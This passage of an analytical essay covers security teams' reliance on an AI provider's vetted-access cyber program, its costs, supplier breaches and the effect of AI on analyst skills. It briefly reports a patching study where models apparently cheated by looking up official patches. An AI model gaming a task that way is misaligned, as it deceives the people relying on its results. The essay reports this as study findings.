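| Defense Access | Multi-factor login, and new access keys for its software at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | The same key rule, a login method that resists phishing, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection |

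These requirements are sensible, since a stolen CVP account would be useful to a criminal. They can also change after a team has joined. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login too, and will stop allowing long-lived access keys. A two-person team that connected its alert software with such a key in October has about ten weeks to rebuild the connection.

Approved users also accept closer monitoring. Anthropic keeps their data by default, and its staff may review conversations that the automatic checks flag. The French trade site LeMagIT, in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), describes the deal as more surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. That is accurate about the surveillance, but Defense Access still blocks most offensive work.

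Data retention can be a serious obstacle. An incident responder at a hospital works with logs that may contain patients' names, and a consultant may have promised a client that no outside company will store its files. Anthropic's introduction of a 30-day retention period with Fable 5 deterred some large companies, according to Techdirt. Organizations that already have an exemption can use the CVP for internal work without having their data retained.

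Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for other customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, says it combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organizations will be able to keep the data in cloud storage they control, but the system is not yet generally available.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Requiring a violation gives honest users some protection, but Anthropic decides whether one has occurred, and an authorized attack looks much like a real one. A team can also lose access by accident, because every administrator of an organization's developer account counts toward the user limit in Red Team Access and Specialized Access. If a firm with 75 approved users adds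 another administrator, all its workspaces lose access to the program until someone removes a user.

Mistakes in the vetting are also likely. In July, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants. Applicants can try again after seven days.

### Who is left out

Freelance penetration testers lose the most, because Red Team Access is closed to individuals. Registering a company may not help, since a small firm usually needs two certified testers. If a business relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply, so a freelancer cannot work under a client's approval.

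The rules on a firm's age and recent work create a similar problem for new firms, which have to win their first clients without the model their larger competitors use. Red Team Access is also unavailable on Anthropic's Team plan, which many small companies use, so those companies must first move to an Enterprise plan or a developer account.

A student who hunts for bugs in the evenings can apply as an individual, and a university can apply as an organization. But every applicant has to describe their security work, which is hard for someone who has not started any. A student without a paid plan cannot apply alone. These restrictions matter because many employers now want beginners to have hands-on experience with AI agents.

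People whom Anthropic turns down can still use the generally available models, so they are at a disadvantage mainly in offensive work. A freelancer can still do that work with older tools or with an open-weight model, which requires no ID check, but may take longer to finish a test than a 50-person firm with Red Team Access. Over time this could push clients toward larger firms, though nobody has yet published figures showing this.

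### A new model produces a new list of flaws

Critics of provider dependence also argue that if a team relies on a model to find vulnerabilities, the company that updates the model changes what counts as a vulnerability. A program could pass a scan on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even though its code hadn't changed.

Anthropic's figures show how large such a change can be. The company tested how many of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 percent, a difference of about 150 flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in scans of Firefox, although each earlier round had left fewer bugs to find.

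Taken literally, the argument is wrong. The 150 flaws were in the code whether or not a model found them, and maintainers, not Anthropic, decide whether a report describes a real vulnerability in their software. Curl's maintainer rejected most of the Anthropic reports he had judged. A better model also identifies flaws more accurately, so a team should want the update.

The argument is much better as a description of how offices work. A busy team fixes what is on its list, and few people look for what is missing. If a new version of the model rates a type of flaw as less severe, the team may stop fixing it without ever deciding to. A manager who sees the number of open flaws double in November may blame the developers when a new model caused the increase. And a company that promises its customers to fix every critical finding within 30 days has let its supplier decide how much work that promise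 involves.

Antivirus companies have always changed what their products detect several times a day. But an antivirus rule usually concerns one threat, while a new AI model can change the verdict on everything it processes.

### Prices after the free credits

The argument about price is that a provider could offer a tool free or below cost, leading customers to stop paying for other tools and let contracts with outside testers lapse. Some of those competitors would close, and the provider could then charge more because its customers would have no alternative.

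Anthropic has given usage credits to Glasswing partners and, through a fund described in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), to open-source developers. Maintainers can spend these credits only with Anthropic, and will probably build routines around Claude while the credits last. The company also has investors to satisfy. It had just filed confidentially to list its shares when Abdullahi, in *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, called the launch of Fable a critical test of whether Anthropic could turn technical success into lasting market value.

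So far there is no case of Anthropic raising a price after its competitors had gone. The closest example is its changing terms for Fable. Subscribers' plans first included the model for a limited period. After the June shut-off, subscribers had it for another week, with use capped at half their weekly allowance, and from 8 July they had to pay for it separately. By December, the larger individual plans included it again. Anthropic announced the July change in advance, and the later one favored subscribers. Still, a freelancer with a fixed budget would have had to recalculate the tool's cost several times in six months.

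The argument depends on whether customers can return to the product they replaced. For example, a company might replace a code scanner that costs $60,000 a year with an AI tool that costs $20,000. If the AI price triples, the company is back where it started, apart from the trouble of switching. If the price rises to $90,000, the company can return to the old scanner, provided the seller is still in business and someone on the team remembers how to use it. If the scanner is no longer available, its price no longer limits what the AI company can charge.

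Competition from other AI models may protect customers from high prices better than competition from older scanners does. IDM reported that when Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, it predicted that cheap, fast models with strong hacking ability were "around the corner". If so, a provider will find it hard to charge much next year for this year's abilities. It could still charge a great deal for its newest model, and a bank that believes attackers have something similar may feel it has to pay.

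### The provider as a target

A company that supplies many security teams is an attractive target for attackers. On 26 October, a startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which invites outsiders to test its systems and report what they find.

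The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT, not by attacking Claude. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that they reached pay and job offers, meeting transcripts, and internal messages that discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has named the software or the flaws.

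Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the agents never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum.

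Cathedral and Anthropic also describe the attack differently. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a supplier's. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. Cathedral, which sells security and has raised $160 million, benefits if the attack looks dramatic, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. But both agree that outsiders got in, which is what matters to a customer.

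Security teams can take some reassurance from Anthropic's reply that their conversations with Claude stayed out of reach, but that may not cover everything they have given the company. A CVP application can include a test report, the name of the red team's leader and a description of the systems that team attacks. Chowdhary's list does not include these applications, which would be useful to a spy, and Anthropic now holds many of them in one place.

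It was also the year's second reported break-in through a supplier. In April, CBS News reported that Anthropic was investigating whether a small group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos in a vendor's systems. At that point the company had found no sign that the group had got beyond those systems. If the report was right, unvetted people were using the restricted model within weeks of its launch.

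A business can also depend on an AI company indirectly, through its security vendors. ArmorCode, a security company, joined the CVP in August so that its researchers could study how attackers might combine separate flaws (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). An ArmorCode customer that has no contract with Anthropic could still be affected if that access stopped. A company might use three security vendors to spread its risk and find that all three run on the same model.

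### Other vendors and other models

The usual reply to these worries is that security teams already depend on outside companies to store their logs and protect their laptops. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing far more disruption than Anthropic's customers had in June. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed because going without such a product would have been more dangerous.

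This is a good answer to anyone who wants to avoid AI providers altogether, but a weaker one for a team that already has ten critical suppliers and is considering an eleventh. An AI provider may also refuse a file because the contents look like hacking, which a log storage company does not normally do.

Security teams could also reduce their dependence on Anthropic by using rival programs. OpenAI has a program for defenders called Daybreak and has developed models for security work. Around the time of Glasswing's expansion in June, Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* reported that OpenAI was testing one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected users. A second supplier would help a team through an outage, a price rise or a withdrawn approval at Anthropic. It would help less with US export restrictions, which the government can impose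 on OpenAI too. The models are also not interchangeable. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

Open-weight models go further, because nobody can switch off a copy running on a team's own computers. The best are some months behind the leading commercial models, which is close enough for much defensive work. When Anthropic checked the flaws in the Amazon report, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found them all and wrote the same exploit demonstration as Fable. The flaws were simple, and Anthropic wanted to show that Fable had added nothing dangerous, so the test does not prove that Kimi could replace Mythos on hard problems. But a team that had Kimi running in June could have carried on with simpler work like this.

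Criminals can download open-weight models as easily as defenders can, and the NCSC has already seen attackers using cheap ones, so Anthropic's vetting can't keep hacking ability away from attackers for good. It can delay them by some months, giving defenders with the better model time to find and patch flaws first. Those months are useful because companies install patches slowly.

There is also good evidence that attackers want these tools. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. Van de Meer's view that some barrier is right seems hard to dispute, and it justifies checking who people are and what they are working on. But it does not explain why a competent tester who works alone should be ineligible for Red Team Access when a firm with two certified testers can apply. Anthropic could let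 solo testers qualify with a certification and references from clients, though it would then have more applications to review.

### What a team can do, and what it costs

The cheapest precaution is to check whether the model's behavior has changed. A team can save 100 old alerts for which it knows the right answers and run them again after each update. Each run would cost less than $190 at the April prices for Mythos Preview. Choosing the alerts and confirming the answers would take perhaps 17 hours, at ten minutes per alert, but the team has to do that only once. For code scans, the team should record which model version produced each finding, so that it doesn't mistake a rise in findings caused by a new model for a decline in code quality.

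The team can use the same 100 alerts to test whether another model could take over. Keeping a second provider ready requires a second contract, another vetting process and someone to check every few months that the connection still works. The team should also keep its instructions and decision rules in its own files rather than inside one provider's product, in a format any model can read.

Running an open-weight model on the team's own hardware protects against the widest range of problems and keeps sensitive logs in the building. But the team has to buy or rent suitable computers, install updates and secure the system itself, which is a lot of work for three people who are already behind on patching. This option makes most sense for routine alert triage, where the volume is high and a smaller model is often good enough.

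Analysts should also practice working without AI. If five of them did this for one shift every quarter, it would take 20 shifts a year, about a month of one person's time. They would get through only a quarter of the day's alerts, so the employer would have to leave the tool running in the background or accept a backlog. The team would learn which alerts it would read first in a real outage, and the practice would help analysts keep skills that people lose when software does the work.

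Few small teams can afford all of this, so they should start with the jobs that cannot wait. A team that uses Claude for both code scans and alerts about stolen passwords should pay for a backup for the alerts first, since a code scan can usually wait 19 days.

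## Whether human judgment stays essential, and how people will learn it

Both sides of the forum debate accept that human judgment stays essential, but "judgment" covers several kinds of decision. Employers leave these decisions to people because AI may decide less well than a person would, or because someone may have to be responsible for the result. Better models weaken only the first reason, since the need for a responsible person would remain even if a model never made a mistake.

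### Five kinds of judgment

| Kind of judgment | Does AI do it worse? | Must someone be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a finding is real | Often, but less so with each generation of models | Rarely |
| Weighing business risk | Yes, where it lacks the facts | Yes, because the business bears the loss |
| Deciding to shut a system down | Sometimes | Yes, if a mistake could hurt people or cost a lot |
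| Handling a case with no precedent | Possibly, but this is hard to test | Depends on what is at stake |
| Being answerable for the result | Skill is not the issue | Always |

Checking a finding depends almost entirely on skill. Once a model gets this right more often than an analyst does, a human check can make the results worse. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 findings and gets 970 right. A tired reviewer catches 20 of the 30 mistakes but also overturns 3 percent of the correct answers, which adds 29 new mistakes. The total rises from 30 mistakes to 39.

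Decisions about business risk can require human judgment both because a model lacks information and because it lacks the right to decide. A hospital may leave a flaw unpatched for a week because the patch would interrupt surgery. A model may not know the surgery schedule, but someone can give it access. However, the hospital and its patients bear the consequences of how much risk is accepted, and improving the model gives it no more right to make that choice for them.

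Defenders often have to shut a system down quickly. An employer may already let software disconnect a single laptop without asking anyone, but would hesitate to let it disconnect a hospital's network. As models become more reliable, employers will probably authorize more shutdowns in advance. Fewer people would then be needed, because they would decide when writing the rules rather than at 3 a.m. during an attack.

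Cases with no precedent are hard to test because a benchmark needs a known right answer. Two models have solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which nobody had planted a flaw, which casts doubt on the idea that AI must fail at unprecedented cases because it learns from past examples. A strange event inside one company's network may still be harder for a model, since some of the relevant facts exist only in colleagues' memories.

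A regulator can fine a company, and the company can dismiss its security chief, but neither can punish a model, however capable it is. The need for someone accountable protects few jobs, because one person can answer for thousands of automated decisions a day. It also does little for safety if that person can't tell good decisions from bad ones. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep some experts even if models outperform them, but most people who exercise judgment in security today do so because AI still makes mistakes they can catch.

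### Flaws in AI-written patches and code

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports how two AI models did at patching six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including one in Linux and one in Chrome. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the safeguards that OpenAI sets for vetted defenders, and Claude Opus 4.8 with CVP access. They made 6,480 attempts. The company, which makes a password manager, excluded 400 in which a model appeared to cheat by looking up the official patch, and sorted the rest:

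| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other significant changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

1Password had expected a success rate above 67 percent. Giving the models only correct information about the flaw and its fix raised the share of clean fixes to 31 percent, so most of the difficulty was in writing the patch. Wrong information about the cause or the fix lowered the share to 15 percent.

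Some of the patches that worked were also fragile. In more than a third of them, the model blocked the route to the dangerous code but left the code itself in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered certain characters out of a user's input, when the proper fix was to replace the component that ran the input as code. A reviewer who only repeats the original attack will see it fail and approve the patch, but an attacker may find another way in.

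1Password chose hard cases, flaws whose fixes involved several files, functions or code paths. It also used the models' default settings and capped their budgets. Critics replied that these constraints may have limited the models' performance. Both models also have successors now, so the 26 percent is a poor guide to what a CVP member would get today.

An attempt cost between $2 and $3 on average. At that price, a team would pay about $10 for four patches, one of them clean, but would still have to work out which one. Anthropic told 1Password that teams should check patches by running them, not just by reading them, and should keep experts as final reviewers "at current model capabilities". This case for human judgment rests on the models' current limits, so it could stop applying as they improve.

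The security company Veracode tests the code that models write when nobody has mentioned security. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published this summer, covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. On average, the models completed about 56 percent of the tasks without introducing a risky flaw, barely better than the 55 percent in Veracode's first report. In October, Veracode announced an average of 62 percent and a record of 73 percent, which Claude Opus 5.5 shared with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

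The progress was uneven. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, went through the October results by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Pass rate, July | Pass rate, October |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a web page that others visit | 15% | 18% |
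| Log injection, which lets an attacker write false entries into a system's logs | 12% | 12.6% |

Log injection matters to a SOC because its analysts and AI tools rely on the logs. Preventing it requires tracing user input through the whole program, while a standard function usually prevents cross-site scripting. Vonk also found that the four categories average 50.4 percent, well below the published 62 percent. Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some of the gain may come from strong models added since July. Customers can buy those models, though, so the gain is real for them.

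Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, so these results help its business. More importantly for the argument about human judgment, neither company gave the same tasks to ordinary developers, who also write flawed code. The results support checking AI-written code, but they can't show that people would have written better code.

### AI agents in SOC work

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on first-line triage. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack, through a monitoring system and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which the attack had caused. For each alert, an AI agent could search the records before dismissing the alert or passing it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organizing the agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1. The best one missed 91 of the 225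 attack alerts (40.4 percent).

The agents often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. One of them dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something. An experienced analyst knows that a search can also come back empty because it covered the wrong hour. Telling an agent to review its own answer didn't help. In one of the five setups, this corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

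Tsegai and colleagues then built a different system from the same model. One agent investigates and commits to an answer, another challenges that answer without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1 percent) and sent about 230 alerts to analysts, nearly all of them real. Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a team's own hardware, did almost as well in this design.

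The 40 percent miss rate therefore came mostly from how people had set up the agents. The better system still depends on human judgment, since the researchers decided that dismissing an alert requires more evidence, but a vendor has to make that decision only once for all its customers. The attack was also noisy, with two kinds of website scanning causing 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the test provides little evidence about quiet intruders.

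Quiet intruders were a large part of the problem in *SecRespond*, where Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised servers, along with a security product's alerts and scan results. Each model had to reconstruct the attack and plan the repair. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 72.4 percent, and no model handled even one server completely.

The models reliably found problems that an alert pointed to but struggled with those that had set off no alert. On average, they detected 75.4 percent of the expected findings about the intruders' programs and other traces, but 58.8 percent of those about persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an attacker back in after a restart. Their repair plans were worse than their detection. They tended to suggest the obvious first fix and leave out the rest, which is dangerous because the team may believe the attacker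 has gone.

Simbian, a company that sells a security product, got a similar result when it had models hunt for 105 attack procedures in logs. MSSP Alert reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 46 percent, and that every model missed whole categories of attack. All the models failed, but Simbian chose the 50 percent pass mark itself, so their scores are more informative than the failures.

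Other results favor the models. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognized nearly all the false alarms in two sets of alerts and also did well on the real attacks. The researchers suggested that newer models may need less help from the software around them. The sets were small, with 100 and 35 alerts. The smaller one contained only five real attacks and came from a public 2017 dataset that the model may have seen in training.

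None of these SOC studies included the models that CVP members now use, such as Opus 5.5, which completed 34 of 50 attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, so the studies' scores are best read as a minimum for current models. The gap between problems that trigger an alert and those that don't may last longer, because searching without a starting point is harder for people too. If it does, human judgment will be needed most in the work of level 2 and 3 analysts and least in triage, where those analysts learned their trade.

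### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

An analyst who has closed several hundred alerts about VPNs can notice the one that doesn't fit. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *How AI tools shape expertise in cybersecurity professionals* describes researcher Celia Chen's interviews on this subject with staff at US national laboratories, technology companies, banks and infrastructure operators. It argues that if AI takes over the routine work that trained people's judgment, the profession will have to develop expertise differently.

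Employers still want that expertise. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* discusses an ISC2 survey in which 62 percent of professionals said AI had not reduced the need for foundational skills. It adds that entry-level workers now supervise models and check their first results instead of sifting through raw logs.

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how slowly a cut in junior hiring would affect the number of experienced people. In the model, a group of employers has 100 senior staff, and eight leave each year. The employers hire 20 juniors a year, and eight of those become senior after four years, so the number of seniors stays at 100.

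Then the employers halve junior hiring to ten a year. Nothing changes for four years, because the juniors they hired earlier are still moving up. From the fifth year only four people are promoted annually, while 8 percent of the seniors still leave. Each year's total is 92 percent of the previous one plus four:

| Years after the cut | Senior staff |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 96 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 15 | 70 |
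| 20 | 63 |

The number of seniors tends toward 50, because at that size the 8 percent who leave equal the four who are promoted. A manager who cut junior hiring would save money at once and see no shortage of seniors for four years, by which time the manager may have left. Reversing the cut would also take four years to affect the number of seniors.

The result depends on how many juniors make it to senior level as well as on how many the employers hire:

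| Change from the original situation | Seniors after ten years | Long-run number |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring halves, four in ten juniors become senior as before | 80 | 50 |
| Hiring falls by two-thirds, four in ten become senior | 74 | 33 |
| Hiring halves, only three in ten become senior | 75 | 38 |
| Hiring halves, five in ten become senior | 85 | 63 |
| Hiring halves, eight in ten become senior | 100 | 100 |

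If AI helped twice as large a share of juniors reach senior level, halving the intake would still produce as many seniors. If relying on AI kept juniors from learning, the shortage would be worse than one would expect from the hiring figures. Faster training alone would help less than it seems to. If the same four people each year were promoted after three years instead of four, employers would get some of them sooner but would still have 50 seniors in the long run.

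A smaller senior staff may also be enough. Eighty people can do the work of 100 if AI makes each of them 25 percent more productive, although 50 people would have to be twice as productive. In ten years, models may do most of what senior staff do now. An employer that stops training people is assuming that AI will reduce its need for senior staff. If that assumption is wrong, it may be unable to hire replacements quickly, because other employers may have stopped training people too.

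### Does using AI weaken learning?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the original argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a system in which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't use. A more reliable system gives them less practice. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that later operators won't have those skills.

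Security analysts get more practice with real incidents than operators at a 1983 power plant did, because SOCs face attackers often, even if software closes the easy alerts. But today's senior analysts resemble the first generation of operators at automated plants, since they learned to do triage before AI did it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this argument in a randomized experiment. Their 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the full answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

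The group with AI scored 50 percent on average, and the group without it scored 67 percent. The difference was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, which is close to the skill someone needs to check AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could easily have been chance. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which may be how they learned.

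Scores also varied with how people used the assistant, according to Anthropic's summary. Four people who let it do everything were the fastest and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86 percent. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions.

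The experiment is good evidence that people learn less about a new tool if AI does the work for them. It is weaker evidence about careers, since the quiz came right after the task and the participants were programmers, not security analysts. The assistant was also an older chatbot, GPT-4o. Current agents can do a whole task without help, so it is easier to finish one without learning anything. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research in an Anthropic program, so neither had an obvious interest in finding that AI harms learning.

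*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a larger experiment, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, that had a similar result. Some of the nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students practiced with a chatbot that could supply answers, and others with an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem. Practice scores rose by 48 percent with the chatbot and by 127 percent with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent worse than students who had never had AI, while the tutor group did no worse.

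The students' practice results were a misleading measure of how much they had learned. Most respondents to Swimlane's survey said AI was helping them develop their skills, but they could also be misjudging their learning, since analysts who solve harder cases with AI may be getting better answers without becoming more skilled.

Two other studies are less conclusive. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed, but they may have been struggling already. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those on the team lists for two elite competitions. The researchers think that such competitions, which don't allow AI, select people who use it to practice more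 rather than to avoid practice.

Experts may lose skills too. Fluency Security, a security vendor, cites a study of doctors at four Polish centers who check the bowel for growths called adenomas. Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, senior analysts need practice as well as juniors, and the model above is too optimistic because it assumes nobody's skills decline.

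Some evidence points the other way. Tsipursky mentions a study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, includes a Microsoft trial with 149 novice analysts. Those using Microsoft's Security Copilot were 25.9 percent faster and 7 percent more accurate. But Microsoft was testing its own product, and these figures measure how novices perform with the tool, not what they can do without it.

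The same confusion affects much of the hopeful argument. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Will Forge the Next Generation of Cybersecurity Talent* promises that AI will dramatically shorten the learning curve, so that new hires contribute much sooner. They may well do so, but this can happen because the software does the difficult part. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37 percent described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. The paper warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. A junior analyst who uses AI to take apart a malicious program may be unable to tell whether the analysis is right.

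Meier (2026), in *Chess Masters, Fable, and the Path to More Effective Cybersecurity*, recalls that when a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, nobody concluded that chess computers should be banned. Chess players train with computers far stronger than they are, which is a good reply to the claim that better machines make human skill pointless or impossible to learn. But tournaments forbid computers during play, so players regularly find out how well they play without one. An analyst whose AI tool is always on may not find out how well they work alone until the tool fails.

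Security writers were still debating the question in November. A few days after Goldfarb and Kjoelen published their warnings, Livingston (2026) asked in *Is AI dulling skills — or creating smarter cybersecurity professionals?* whether newcomers would develop the instincts they need or entirely new kinds of expertise. They could develop both, but someone who directs AI agents still has to notice when an agent has closed the alert for a real attack after a single search found nothing.

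The experiments support the claim that people learn less when AI replaces their effort, but may lose little or nothing when it makes them think. No one has shown how common each kind of use is at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' data show how people use skills they already have, while the studies that measure learning are small. It does not claim that AI is already reducing learning on a large scale.

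### How to train people without the routine cases

Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* that colleges are introducing courses for the AI era and businesses are trying new ways to keep employees alert. The usual proposals for analysts are simulated incidents, periods of work without AI, and apprenticeships. None of the studies described here tested these in a SOC, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on results from other fields.

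In a simulated incident, analysts investigate a staged attack. The trainer knows the right answer, can include more attacks than a normal week brings, and can repeat the exercise with the next group. Trainers could use the benchmark Wang and colleagues have published, which includes ten compromised servers and 280 points that a good investigation should cover. A SOC could have juniors work through one server a month and compare their reports with an AI model's.

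Bainbridge recommended simulators too, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Training should therefore teach general strategies, such as checking whether a search could have found anything before trusting an empty result. Simulations also lack real consequences, so an analyst can learn from them how to spot a stolen password but may learn less about telling a hospital director that the network has to be shut down.

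Working without AI gives beginners real practice. One such shift per quarter would prepare a team for an outage, but four days a year is too little for a beginner. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. In the large SOC from the earlier example, analysts review 80 of the 800 alerts that the tool closes each day, at five minutes each. The SOC could give juniors those 80 alerts without showing them the tool's answer. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 13 hours instead of seven, which would add a little less than one shift of work a day.

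Having juniors review alerts without seeing the tool's answer would also be a better check on the tool, because they couldn't just agree with it. Nearly all the alerts would be harmless, so someone should mix in old ones from real attacks to keep the juniors attentive and measure how many they catch.

An apprenticeship gives a junior regular time with a senior colleague, who can explain why a case that looked harmless wasn't. In the example with halved hiring, the employers have at most 40 juniors at once. Two hours a week with each would take 80 hours a week, the full working time of two seniors. If this raised the share of juniors who become senior from four in ten to five in ten, the long-run number of seniors would rise from 50 to about 63. That would be a very large gain for the time involved, but I know of no data on whether two hours a week would achieve it.

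The cheapest measure is to change how juniors use the AI they already have. A manager can ask them to write down their own conclusion before they see the tool's, or to explain the tool's reasoning to a colleague. AI companies also offer learning modes meant to build understanding. The mathematics trial best supports this approach, since the tutor that made students work avoided the harm caused by the chatbot that gave answers.

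A large managed security provider could test these ideas fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign 50 new analysts to review alerts with or without seeing the tool's answer, then have all of them investigate the same incidents without AI after six months. The sample would be about the size of Shen and Tamkin's, which is large enough to detect a big difference in skill but probably not a small one.
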